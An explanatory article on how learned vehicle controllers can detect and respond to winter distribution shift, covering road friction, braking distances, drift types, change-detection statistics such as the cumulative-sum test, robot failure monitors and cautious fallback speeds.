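# Adapting a learned controller when conditions or preferences change

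## What changes when a learned controller meets its first winter

A learned controller is a system that turns sensor readings into actions, such as steering and braking, using rules learned at least partly from data. Cars, drones, warehouse robots and software assistants can run on such controllers. Developers usually train a controller, test it, release it, and retrain it only when its performance has dropped far enough to justify it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern "train-then-fix" and find it throughout the history of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, did not learn during the match, and fixed controllers have since flown stratospheric balloons and controlled the plasma in fusion reactors.

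A learned controller can work without adaptation if the task stays as it was in training, as it does in Go, but road conditions change. A car trained on summer roads meets ice within months of its release, and by then its owner may also want it to behave differently. Adapting the controller means noticing such changes and adjusting the car's behaviour to suit them, preferably without losing the skills it already had.

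### The control loop

A controller repeats four steps many times a second. It senses the state of the car and the road, predicts what the possible actions would do, chooses one and carries it out. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs this loop 20 times a second in a simulated car.

Learning can enter at several points. Perception is usually a neural network that turns camera images into lane positions, distances and other vehicles. A dynamics model predicts what an action will do to the car. Engineers write it as

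x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

where x is the state (position, speed, heading), u is the action (steering angle, brake pressure) and f is the rule that links them, which may come from physics, from data or from both. To look three seconds ahead at 20 steps a second, the controller applies f sixty times in a row and feeds each prediction into the next, so a small error at the start can grow large.

The policy is the learned rule for choosing an action from what the controller has observed. Some controllers have a policy and no explicit prediction step, while others use the dynamics model to search for a good action each time they act. Both kinds use a reward, a number that measures how good an outcome was. The reward shapes the policy during training, and a similar score ranks the candidate plans in a controller that plans as it drives.

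### Friction and braking distance

Winter affects the car's motion mainly through the friction coefficient μ, which is the largest force a tyre can exert along the road divided by the load on the tyre. The force depends on how hard the wheel is braking. *Feasibility of Using Friction Indicators to Improve Winter Maintenance Operations and Mobility* (Al-Qadi, Loulizi and colleagues, 2002) describes how friction climbs to a peak as the brake slows the wheel, then falls until the wheel locks. On dry or wet roads, the peak comes when the wheel turns 10 to 20 percent slower than it would if it rolled freely. On ice and snow, tests at a Canadian airport put the peak near 32 percent, so the best way to brake changes in winter along with the available force. Tyre, road texture, load, speed and temperature also affect μ.

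With every wheel braking at the peak, the car decelerates at μg, where g is 9.81 m/s². The mass of the car cancels out, as the Finnish consultancy Teconer (2022) points out, because a heavier car presses its tyres down harder in the same proportion. A car that decelerates steadily from speed v stops after

distance = v² / (2μg)

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car's braking distance is 10.9 m when the friction coefficient μ is 0.9 and 98 m when μ is 0.1. Because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, a car with one-ninth the friction must drive at one-third the speed to stop in the same distance, which is about 17 km/h on the ice. These figures exclude the distance the car covers before the brakes act.

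Those two values of μ lie towards the ends of the range that road authorities use. The table lists the Finnish road administration's classes, as Al-Qadi and colleagues reproduce them, with the braking distance the formula gives for each.

| Road surface | μ | Braking distance from 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Bare and dry | 0.45–1.00 | 10–22 m |
| Bare and wet | 0.30–0.44 | 22–33 m |
| Rough packed ice and snow | 0.25–0.29 | 34–39 m |
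| Tightly packed snow | 0.20–0.24 | 41–49 m |
| Icy | 0.15–0.19 | 52–66 m |
| Wet ice | 0.00–0.14 | 70 m or more |

Teconer gives a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.80 ± 0.10 for a dry road and 0.20 or less for thick, hard ice. So 0.9 describes a good dry road, and 0.1 describes wet ice, which is much more slippery than the packed snow of an ordinary winter drive. Al-Qadi and colleagues report that in braking tests from 40 km/h, stopping on ice typically took two to three times the distance it took on packed snow. They also cite a Japanese model of rear-end collisions in which a crash became more likely than not once μ fell below 0.2.

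The exact limits of each class are less reliable. Wallman and Åström warn in *Friction measurement methods and the correlation between road friction and traffic safety* that every country has its own instruments and that the readings are not directly comparable. Readings from devices at a NASA test site in Virginia differed by as much as 50 percent. For wet asphalt, the Burckhardt model, a standard formula for tyre force, gives a peak friction coefficient near 0.8 with its usual parameters, about twice the Finnish figure.

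Steering uses the same friction as braking. The sideways and braking accelerations, combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, cannot exceed μg. To follow a bend with a radius of 50 m at 50 km/h, a car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, or 3.9 m/s². On a road with μ = 0.9, the total available is 8.8 m/s², which leaves 7.9 m/s² for braking. On ice with μ = 0.1, the total is just under 1 m/s², a quarter of what the bend alone requires, so the car slides wide whether it brakes or not. The fastest it can take that bend on the ice is 25 km/h.

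### The first icy morning

Suppose the car has driven on dry and wet asphalt since May. One December morning there is snow on its street and a film of ice at the junction.

Winter first impairs perception, because snow covers the lane markings and, as it falls, scatters the signals that cameras and laser scanners depend on. Developers can train a controller to handle some of this. *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (2025) describes a network that infers the centre of the lane from other visual cues when snow hides the markings, and one of its lane-keeping controllers held the lane more precisely than the others tested. However, the tests set the friction coefficient μ to 0.5 to represent ice or packed snow, while on the Finnish scale 0.5 corresponds to a bare, dry road. The tests therefore support the claim about hidden markings much better than any claim about ice.

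The dynamics model can fail even when the camera works perfectly. Its data come from asphalt, so it predicts that full braking will stop the car in 11 m, and the controller chooses a plan the car cannot carry out. *MetaKoopman* (Selim, Bhat and Johansson, 2026) reports this failure with a 37.5-ton autonomous truck and trailer on real snow and ice. When a virtual obstacle appeared on an icy road, fixed dynamics models misjudged whether the truck could brake in time. With a model that updated itself from the most recent driving, the planner changed lanes instead.

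A policy links observations directly to actions, so if a junction looks as it did in October, the policy brakes where it braked in October. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) shows how much a policy's performance can drop outside its training conditions, at least in simulation. The policy's reported success rate was 90.11 percent. It fell to 18.7 percent with other initial states, weather and threshold settings, and to 16.9 percent when the vehicle was also required to remain recoverable. Feedback from a single operating point had shaped the policy, and a test under the training conditions could not have detected the weakness. The study does not isolate the effect of friction, and its worst weather condition also had a different starting speed, so the figures cannot be applied to ice.

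Training on a wider range of surfaces helps. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) reports that policies whose training included ice consistently did better in simulated turns with abrupt friction changes than policies trained only on asphalt.

The reward can also be wrong for winter. For example, it might subtract points during training for every second the car spends below the speed limit. That would discourage needlessly slow driving in July, but in December it would favour 50 km/h on a street where the car needs to do 17, because the designers balanced time against risk for dry roads.

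Setting everything for ice from the start would avoid these failures, but few owners would accept the loss of performance. Yang and colleagues note that safety limits strict enough for ice severely restrict a car on dry asphalt, and that limits suited to asphalt are unsafe on ice.

### Three kinds of change

When a learned controller performs poorly in its first winter, the usual cause is what engineers call distribution shift, a difference between the situations it met in training and those it meets in use. How the controller should respond depends on what has shifted. Researchers who study data streams distinguish P(X), how often each input X occurs, from P(y|X), which answer y is right for a given input. For a car, the right answer is the right action.

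In virtual drift, a controller has to learn to handle new inputs, but the right answers to the old ones stay valid. The day after a snowfall, the road may be clear and dry while the verges are white and the shadows long. These images are new to the car, but the right steering is the same as in August. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) defines the term this way and acknowledges that earlier work used it in several other ways. Its definition includes inputs that were previously just rare. For example, if a car trained on only a handful of night drives makes many of its December trips in the dark, the errors in its roughly correct rule for night driving begin to matter.

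In real drift, the same input calls for a different action. Black ice is an obvious example. Because the layer is thin and clear, the image matches a damp October road, but braking as in October ends in a slide. Motorcycle Minds (2023), writing for riders, stresses that nobody can correctly estimate a wet road's friction by eye and that even a normal-looking surface may have far less grip than it appears to. Cossu and colleagues accept that some forgetting is desirable when old and new knowledge contradict each other, as they do here. Forgetting the October rule is also awkward for the car, since the ice may melt by noon and the rule will be right again.

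Whether a change counts as virtual or real drift depends on what the controller measures. With only a camera, the same image of a damp-looking road can require one response in summer and another in winter. Adding road temperature and wheel slip to the input makes a damp-looking road at −2 °C a new situation with its own correct response, so the summer and winter rules no longer conflict.

Training data can also make winter look like a virtual drift, in which the controller's inputs change but the right response to them doesn't. Real recordings of emergency braking on snow are expensive and dangerous to collect, so developers add synthetic snow to existing footage. In *muSync-GS*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that such editing typically changes how the road looks but not how the car moves. Their own method estimates friction from the snow's depth and coverage and moves the camera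 accordingly. When they checked three video generators against a vehicle simulator, the generators' errors in the car's forward progress were 20 to 30 times those of their method. The general-purpose generators weren't built to match a vehicle simulator, so the size of that gap exaggerates the new method's advantage, but the problem is real. A controller trained on footage where only the road's appearance has changed has no examples from which to learn that it should brake earlier on snow.

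The third kind of change is in the user's preferences. After a fright at the junction, the owner asks for gentler braking and for main roads only. Formally, this also changes P(y|X), because the right action on the same street is now different. But the road and the car have not changed, so measuring them will not show what the owner wants.

### Where the changes come from

Behdin and colleagues sort changes by their origin and list four sources that act on a controller after release.

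The controller's own actions can also change the conditions it faces. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting the same sort of content changes what its users like. When the ride-hailing company Lyft matches a driver with a rider, the trip moves the driver across the city and so changes which matches are possible next. A fleet of cars that always takes the same side street will pack the snow there into ice.

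External dynamics change regardless of what the controller does, as seasons pass, hardware ages and markets shift. Some of these changes are cyclical and others are random. Goals also change when owners change their minds, regulators tighten a limit or the maker adds a function.

The remaining source is novelty, meaning sequences of actions and observations outside what training covered. Behdin and colleagues consider it inevitable, because the world is more complex than any system within it can represent. They worry most about rare, very harmful events that a system treats as impossible, such as a sheet of ice sliding off the lorry ahead.

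Several sources of trouble usually act together. Behdin and colleagues rate outside dynamics as the main source when developers move a policy from a simulator to a physical robot, with novelty also clearly present. A first winter looks much the same. From their analysis, Behdin and colleagues argue that a controller that still receives a reward signal in service should never stop learning.

### How fast change comes, and how fast a controller can answer

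A car driving onto a shaded bridge can go from dry asphalt to ice within its own length, which Cossu and colleagues would class as abrupt drift. They call a change gradual when old and new conditions overlap for a time, as in November, when dry afternoons follow frosty mornings and frost slowly becomes normal. Tyre wear is incremental because the tyre passes through every stage between new and bald. Winter as a whole is recurring, so last year's data are worth keeping.

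Friction can also change within an hour while the weather stays the same. Al-Qadi and colleagues describe Norwegian trials in which dry sand on a winter road could lose its effect after only 50 vehicles had passed. At a Japanese site, de-icer released from the road surface raised the friction coefficient from about 0.19 to 0.44 after 20 vehicles had spread it with their tyres.

Anti-lock brakes respond fastest, releasing and reapplying the brake within milliseconds to keep each wheel near its peak friction. Within seconds, the controller can estimate the current friction coefficient μ from the way the car responds, or judge the surface from a camera image. Developers can update the software itself over hours. For example, the code-completion tool Cursor Tab turns data from live use into an updated model in 1.5 to 2 hours, according to Behdin and colleagues. A wrong turn of a steering wheel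 can do far more harm than a poor code suggestion, so preparing a car for winter, with new recordings and new safety tests, is more likely to take a season.

Abrupt drift is the hardest to handle because the car can run out of stopping distance before the controller adapts. Yang and colleagues use a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about images, to judge the surface ahead every two seconds. At 50 km/h the car covers 28 m between readings, more than twice its summer braking distance. The system completed all its simulated trials, but it can label the road only as dry, wet or snow, so it would most likely label black ice as wet or dry. Estimates from the car's own response arrive only once the tyres are on the ice. By then, stopping depends on the anti-lock brakes and the speed at which the car reached the bridge. At 50 km/h with μ = 0.1, even perfect anti-lock brakes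 need 98 m to stop the car.

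## Noticing that learned behaviour no longer fits

Each second of delay in detecting ice adds 14 m to the stopping distance of a car driving at 50 km/h. A monitor is software that runs beside the controller to detect such changes. It follows one or more signals and raises an alarm when they leave their normal range. The time between a change and the alarm is the detection delay. Developers can shorten this delay by setting the monitor to respond to weaker evidence, but the monitor will then raise more false alarms, each of which makes the car slow down or hand over control unnecessarily.

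### Unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can compare each camera image with the images from training. Usually it passes the image through a neural network and measures how far the network's internal values are from those the training images produced. A first snowfall and a fogged lens both give a large distance.

The distance shows whether a scene looks new, which is a poor guide to whether the controller will fail. White verges beside a dry road set off an alarm, although the car could drive as it did in August. Black ice looks like a damp road, so the distance stays small and no alarm goes off. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for robot arms, argues that treating everything new as a failure is too restrictive for general-purpose robots, which constantly meet new tasks.

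### Disagreement among models

An ensemble is a set of networks trained to do the same job on different samples of the data. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer in familiar situations but not in unfamiliar ones, where their answers tend to differ. A monitor can measure how much they differ.

An early driving system of this kind came from Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* Each network k in their ensemble learned from an expert's driving to estimate q_k(y|x), the likelihood that the expert would follow path y in scene x. The monitor's signal is the variance of log q_k(y|x) across the networks. The planner, which they call robust imitative planning, also uses the disagreement to choose a path. In its most cautious form it gives each path the lowest score that any network assigns to it, then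 takes the path whose lowest score is highest. Their illustration has three networks and three paths, of which A and B end in a crash:

| | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Network 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Network 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A car that relied only on network 1 would take path A, and one that relied only on network 2 would take path B. The cautious planner takes path C.

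Filos and colleagues trained their system in one town of the CARLA driving simulator and tested it on roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns absent from that town. The cautious planner completed 42 percent of the roundabout runs, against 20 percent for a single network of the same type. On the oddly angled turns, the figures were 87 and 74 percent, with overlapping error margins. A rival method that had scored close to 100 percent on CARLA's standard challenge completed 8 percent of the roundabout runs, so its score on familiar roads was a poor predictor of its performance on new ones.

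The detection test used 50 scenes per method that led to a crash and measured the uncertainty four seconds beforehand, when a car at 50 km/h would still have been 56 m away. The ensemble's variance gave useful warning, but the likelihood from a single network did not. A further version handed control to an expert whenever the variance passed a threshold, then learned from the expert's actions. Its success rate on the hardest tasks rose with up to three demonstrations, though the method had no protection against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older skills through new training.

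An ensemble detects gaps in its training data because its networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs. This can reveal an unfamiliar roundabout, but not black ice, which looks like damp asphalt. If every network has learned from the same damp asphalt, they will all recommend the braking distance for that surface, with little disagreement.

### Prediction error

A residual is the difference between what the dynamics model predicted and what the sensors measured. If the model predicts that the car will decelerate at 3 m/s² under braking and it decelerates at only 1 m/s², the residual is 2 m/s², even if the road looks normal. Residuals can therefore reveal black ice, provided the car brakes or steers hard enough to produce a residual.

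Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, used residuals to decide when a robot should start learning again. Their controller contains a learned dynamics model, which they call a world model, and a policy trained mostly on situations the model generates. While the robot works, the model predicts the next 15 time steps. A monitor later compares these predictions with the measurements and averages the absolute errors over the 15 steps and all measured quantities. It does the same for predicted and actual reward. When either average moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean, the controller starts to retrain both the model and the policy on new data only. It stops retraining when the errors, the reward and several internal training measures have settled.

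Their experiments covered three robots. In a simulated walking figure, they halved the gear ratio of a random joint, and over ten runs the figure was mostly walking again within two minutes of simulated time. A simulated four-legged robot lost two-thirds of the speed of its right hind leg's motors and took about four minutes on average to walk steadily, although the system abandoned one additional run that never recovered. The third robot was a real one-tenth-scale model car, trained in simulation and then moved to a laboratory track. The residual jumped at once and the car began to crash, but its driving steadied after about eight minutes of learning. The car took around 40,000 steps, over half an hour at 20 steps a second, to regain the reward it had earned in simulation.

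Domberg and Schildbach then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip, which made this the test most like driving on ice for the first time. The car sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20 percent, but the averaged residual hardly changed. The error in how fast the car was turning did show a clear peak, which they think the averaging hid. The car eventually learned to drive a little slower.

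A winter monitor should test the important residuals separately, above all those for turning and deceleration, because averaging 16 independent residuals reduces a one-standard-deviation change in one of them to a quarter of the average's standard deviation. Looking 15 steps ahead also adds a delay. At 20 steps a second, the last measurement arrives 0.75 s after the prediction, by which time a car at 50 km/h has gone another 10 m. A rolling mean also follows slow changes, so gradual tyre wear may never trigger the three-standard-deviation rule.

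### Falling reward and human takeovers

In the sock experiment, the reward revealed a problem that the averaged residual missed. Reward measures the outcome that matters, so it can expose a failing policy even when the dynamics model predicts well. But the model car lost reward by sliding and spinning, which is acceptable on a laboratory track but comes too late as a warning at a junction. A car on the road may also have no trustworthy reward to measure. If the reward still favours driving at the speed limit, it will stay high until the car skids.

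Counting human takeovers requires no model, but takeovers are rare. Suppose a driver takes over once every 500 km, covers 40 km a day, and winter doubles the rate. The expected count rises from 2.4 to 4.8 a month, but even without a change, about one month in ten would have five or more takeovers by chance. A maker with a thousand such cars would see daily takeovers rise from 80 to 160 and could be confident that evening that the rate had changed. Takeovers are therefore good evidence of a seasonal change across a fleet, but poor evidence of a change affecting one car on one bridge. They are also ambiguous, because a driver may take over in response to a change in the road or in their own preferences.

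### The cumulative-sum test

All these signals are noisy, so a monitor needs a rule for telling a real change from a run of bad luck. The simplest rule raises an alarm when one reading is extreme. The British statistician E. S. Page published a better one in 1954, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*, which adds up small pieces of evidence until they amount to a large one:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) > h

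Here z(t) is the residual minus its usual mean, divided by its usual standard deviation; k is the allowance subtracted from each reading, and h is the alarm threshold. With k = 0.5, readings of 1.2, −0.3 and 1.9 take S from 0 to 0.7, back to 0, and then to 1.4.

While nothing has changed, z averages zero, so S tends to fall by 0.5 per reading, and the max stops it from going below zero. If the mean of z rises by one standard deviation, S rises by 0.5 per reading on average and reaches a threshold of 5 after about ten readings. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, recommends setting k to half the shift the user wants to detect quickly, which gives 0.5 here.

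*XCHART Statement* (SAS Institute, 1999) lists the average number of readings before an alarm when readings are independent and normally distributed. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a test for upward shifts raises a false alarm every 931 readings on average and detects a rise of one standard deviation after an average of 10.4. At 10 readings a second, the car would have a false alarm about every 93 seconds and would detect the rise after about one second, or 14 m of travel at 50 km/h.

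No driver would accept a false alarm every minute and a half. One per 100 hours of driving means one per 3.6 million readings, which is beyond the tables, but an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund covers it. If d is the average change in S per reading before the max applies, the mean number of readings to an alarm is about

(e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²), with b = h + 1.166

Before the change, d = −0.5, and setting the result to 3.6 million gives h ≈ 13.2. After the change, d = +0.5, and the same h gives a delay of 26.8 readings. This means the car travels 37 m in the 2.7 seconds before the alarm.

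That is a fairly good trade-off, because false alarms have become almost 4,000 times rarer while the delay has grown by a factor of 2.6. For shifts in either direction, the statistics software maker JMP finds that the single-reading rule takes 44 readings to detect a one-standard-deviation shift, against 10.4 for the cumulative sum, even though it also raises more false alarms.

A different test on the same residual would not help much either. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, cite proofs that, for independent readings with known distributions before and after the change, no test with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay than the cumulative sum test. Faster detection requires a stronger signal. If the ice shifted the residual by three standard deviations and the designers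 set k to 1.5, the delay would drop below four readings, or about 5 m. A weaker signal lengthens the delay: with h = 5 and k = 0.5, the quarter-standard-deviation shift left over from averaging 16 residuals takes 142 readings to detect.

### What correlated residuals do

Those figures assume that each residual is independent of the previous one, which is rarely true in a car. A gust of wind or a rough patch of road affects the residual for longer than a tenth of a second. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* that readings become correlated whenever a system takes them faster than a disturbance dies away. Raising the rate from 10 to 100 readings a second therefore doesn't cut the delay to a tenth of its previous length.

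Positive correlation makes errors of the same sign follow each other, so S climbs even when nothing has changed. In *Performance of Conventional X-bar Chart for Autocorrelated Data Using Smaller Sample Sizes*, Prajapati (2013) reviews half a century of such findings, including those of VanBrackle and Reynolds (1997). In *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation*, they found that positive correlation can make false alarms more frequent, speed up detection of small and moderate shifts, and slow detection of large ones.

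In the car example, suppose each residual has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, and the correlation halves with each further step. The sum of many residuals then has three times the variance it would have if they were independent. With h still at 13.2, a false alarm comes roughly every minute or two instead of once in 100 hours.

Engineers can remove a known correlation by subtracting from each residual the part that the previous one predicts, which here is half the previous residual's value. The corrected residuals are then independent, and Polunchenko and Raghavan confirm that the standard theory applies to them if only the mean has changed. But the subtraction also removes part of the signal. Larsen and colleagues show that the corrected residuals contain the full shift only at the moment of the change, and a constant fraction of it afterwards. With a correlation of 0.5, that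 fraction is one half, which amounts to 0.58 standard deviations of the remaining noise. At one false alarm per 100 hours, detection then takes about 7 seconds, during which the car covers about 100 m, so the 37 m figure is a best case for a shift of this size.

The correction also depends on an accurate correlation model. Prajapati cites research in which errors in this model seriously increased false alarms. Ice may change the correlation as well as the mean, and Polunchenko and Raghavan found that some values of the new correlation make a change especially hard to detect. Developers can check for these problems by running the test on many hours of recorded ordinary driving and counting the alarms, instead of relying on a threshold from a table.

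### Other ways to decide that something has changed

The cumulative-sum test requires the user to specify in advance roughly how large a shift to look for. Several later methods don't require this, but each has its own conditions.

| Method | Main assumptions | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | Independent readings; known distributions before and after the change | Shortest worst-case delay for a given false-alarm rate |
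| Bayesian change-point detection | Independent readings between changes; a chosen type of distribution; a prior rate of change | Correct probabilities if those assumptions hold; no limit on false alarms |
| Adaptive window (ADWIN) | Independent readings within a fixed range | A limit on the chance of a false alarm at each step; probable detection of large differences |
| Conformal threshold | New runs and calibration runs are interchangeable | A limit on the share of successful runs with an alarm; nothing about missed failures |

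Ryan Adams and David MacKay described the Bayesian method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007). It keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of readings since the last change. With each new reading, every run either grows by one or ends, and the method raises the probability of the runs whose data predicted the reading well. The designers must specify how often they expect changes. One change per hour at 10 readings a second gives a prior probability of 1 in 36,000 per reading. After a one-standard-deviation shift of known size, each reading multiplies the odds of a change by about 1.65 on average, so it takes around 21 readings, or 2 seconds, before a change is as likely as not. A wrong prior can cause false alarms or delay detection. The method also estimates when the change occurred.

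ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing* (2007), keeps a window of recent readings and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than a threshold ε, it drops the older part. For parts with n₀ and n₁ readings, scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

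and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. The formula holds for any distribution within the range, and that generality makes it slow. Take a window of 10,000 residuals with a range eight standard deviations wide and δ = 0.002. A one-standard-deviation shift then needs about 570 new readings, nearly a minute of driving. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a version with an approximate guarantee that uses the measured variance, and it needs about 160. Either would do for tyre wear or the gradual arrival of winter, and neither is any use on a frozen bridge.

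Conformal prediction sets a threshold by ranking. The developers record a score, such as the largest residual, for each of n successful drives. To limit false alarms to a share α of successful drives, they set the threshold at the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. For α = 0.1 percent they need at least 999 drives, since otherwise the rank is higher than n. The method works for any distribution of scores but assumes exchangeability, which means that the new drive could have come from anywhere among the recorded ones. This assumption fails when a December drive is compared with drives from July, so the guarantee no longer holds in the conditions the monitor is meant to detect. The alarm may still sound on ice, but a car calibrated in summer could also raise far more false alarms on harmless winter days than α allows.

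In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès handle shifting data by adjusting the threshold after every error, so that the long-run error rate returns to its target. This works well for keeping prediction intervals at their intended coverage. It would fail as an alarm for winter, because frequent alarms in December would raise the threshold until alarms were rare again.

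### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

Most recent work on monitoring learned policies concerns robot arms, particularly those controlled by vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* reports that these models succeed on 80 to 90 percent of the tasks they were trained on and 30 to 60 percent of new ones. A useful monitor therefore has to work on tasks for which nobody has recorded failures.

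The *SAFE* detector reads the last layer of the robot's network. In some of these networks, the internal values during failing runs cluster in one region, even across different tasks. A small additional network learns to turn these values into a failure score, using recorded runs labelled only "succeeded" or "failed". It adds less than a millisecond to each decision. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a conformal threshold, which varies over the course of the run.

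The simulated tests used three models and two sets of tasks, and some tasks were held back from training. In the table, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A score of 78 means that a randomly chosen failed run ranks above a randomly chosen successful one 78 percent of the time.

| Detector | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own uncertainty about its output (best of four measures) | 55.8 | 61.6 |
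| Consistency of successive plans, 10 samples | 63.5 | 65.1 |
| LogpZO, a learned novelty detector | 79.7 | 71.0 |
| Distance to stored successes and failures | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| *SAFE*, best version on each | 82.3 | 78.0 |

The first two rows average over fewer models than the rest because those methods do not apply to every model. LogpZO was among the best detectors in an earlier comparison on single tasks, but its score fell by almost nine points on new tasks. The *SAFE* detector's score fell less, but it leads plain distance by only four points, and a score of 78 means many missed failures or many false alarms at any threshold. The conformal limit on false alarms came from familiar tasks, so it does not strictly extend to new ones. One version of the *SAFE* detector was also ahead in tests on a real robot arm, with 13 tasks and 60 recorded runs of each.

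For a car, the larger obstacle is the training data. The real-arm tests needed 30 failures per task, which are much safer to collect when a robot drops a pot than when a car slides into a junction. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), needs only recordings of successful runs. One half of it compares the overlapping parts of successive plans, on the principle that a policy is failing if its plans keep contradicting each other. Because a policy can also be consistently wrong, the other half uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. A car that braked on black ice as if on asphalt would be consistently wrong, so it would depend on the second half, which can react only after the car has visibly failed to slow.

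Consistency checks also take computing time. In the *SAFE* tests, drawing ten possible actions instead of one slowed two of the models by factors of 1.5 and 2.2. The stated aim of both *VLA-FAIL* (2026), for models that developers have fine-tuned, and *Progress Probes* (2026) is to reduce computation. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) looks for signs of failure within recorded runs, and *ReAP* (2026) moves from recognising failures in images to predicting the risk of a particular action. Predicting the risk of an action suits black ice best, since the same damp-looking street is safe at 17 km/h and dangerous at 50 km/h.

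### Why gentle driving says nothing about grip

A monitor that watches residuals has a blind spot no statistical test can remove. When the driver or controller asks for a deceleration a, the car delivers roughly

the smaller of a and μg

As long as the deceleration a is below μg, the friction coefficient μ does not affect the result. Braking at 0.8 m/s² requires a μ of only 0.08, so a gently driven car slows almost identically on dry asphalt and on wet ice. The residual stays near zero, and so does the cumulative sum. Such braking shows only that μ is at least 0.08. The wheels slip slightly even in light braking, and some friction estimators try to use this, but the differences between surfaces are then small and easily lost in sensor noise.

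Detecting a change requires what control engineers call excitation, which means inputs varied and strong enough for the quantity of interest to affect the measurements. In the cumulative-sum example, the 2.7-second delay starts only when the tyres reach their limit, which may be long after the car has driven onto the ice. A cautious driver can cross a frozen town without producing any reading that reveals the ice, then discover it when braking hard for a child who steps into the road.

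The car could create the excitation itself with a short test brake, for example by commanding a deceleration of 2 m/s² for half a second on a straight street. If the car reaches that deceleration, it loses 3.6 km/h and μ is at least 0.2, which rules out ice on the Finnish scale. If μ is 0.1, the deceleration stops at just under 1 m/s² and leaves a residual of about 1 m/s². With sensor noise a third of that size, the shift is three standard deviations, and a cumulative-sum test tuned for it needs fewer than four readings, so half a second is enough. Ruling out packed snow as well would require almost 3 m/s², which passengers would notice.

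In an icy bend, the test could start the slide it was meant to prevent. A driver close behind, possibly on the same ice, has to react to brake lights that come on for no visible reason. The result also applies only to the road under the tyres. The street can be dry there and still have a film of ice at the junction 40 m further on.

These risks are small on a straight road near freezing, at moderate speed and with nobody close behind. In those conditions, a test every few hundred metres is probably better than not knowing, and better than driving everywhere at 17 km/h, which would add 70 seconds to every half-kilometre. On a warm dry day the test is very unlikely to find anything, so even a small risk isn't worth taking. A car with separate control of its axles can drive one axle while braking the other, which loads the tyres without slowing the car much.

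The least disruptive test uses a stop the car has to make anyway. The car brakes at 2 m/s² early and eases off if the tyres grip, instead of braking gently at first and harder near the line. The test has to start early enough that the car can still stop if the road is slippery. From 50 km/h on ice with μ = 0.1, starting 100 m before the line leaves just enough room. If the test starts at 60 m, it detects the ice equally well, but the car crosses the line at 31 km/h.

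## Slowing down, restricting service or stopping

An alarm shows that conditions have changed, but not how much grip is left. Until the controller has a better estimate of grip, it needs a fallback, which is a simple, tested behaviour for when the main policy is unreliable. The car can slow down as if the road were icy, ask a person for help, or pull over. A fleet operator can also keep its cars off the road.

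### Driving as if the road were icy

The simplest fallback is to assume a low friction coefficient μ and drive slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road that is visibly clear. If the brakes act after a delay t, the car first covers a distance vt and then its braking distance. The highest safe speed v is the one that uses up the clear distance d exactly:

vt + v²/(2μg) = d

Solving for v gives

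v = μg (√(t² + 2d/(μg)) − t)

With 60 m of clear road, a one-second delay and μ = 0.9, the safe speed v is 24.9 m/s, or about 90 km/h. The car covers 25 m before the brakes act and 35 m while braking. With μ = 0.1, v drops to 9.9 m/s, or about 36 km/h, and the car needs 50 m of the 60 m to brake. The table gives the safe speed for other cases.

| μ | 60 m clear, 1 s delay | 60 m clear, 2 s delay | 30 m clear, 1 s delay |
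|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 km/h | 70 km/h | 57 km/h |
| 0.3 | 58 km/h | 50 km/h | 38 km/h |
| 0.2 | 49 km/h | 43 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 0.1 | 36 km/h | 33 km/h | 24 km/h |

A second of extra delay lowers the safe speed by 20 km/h on dry asphalt but by only 3 km/h on ice, where braking takes up most of the stopping distance. Faster reactions therefore help little on ice. Identifying the surface helps more, because a car that can tell it is on packed snow (μ = 0.2) rather than wet ice can safely go 13 km/h faster.

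Whenever ice is plausible, it is better to assume low friction. If the road turns out to be dry, the trip takes longer than necessary. Driving 5 km takes 8 minutes 20 seconds at 36 km/h, against 6 minutes at 50 km/h. Assuming a dry road when there is ice is far worse, since a car doing 90 km/h would still be travelling at 84 km/h when it reached the obstacle after 35 m of braking.

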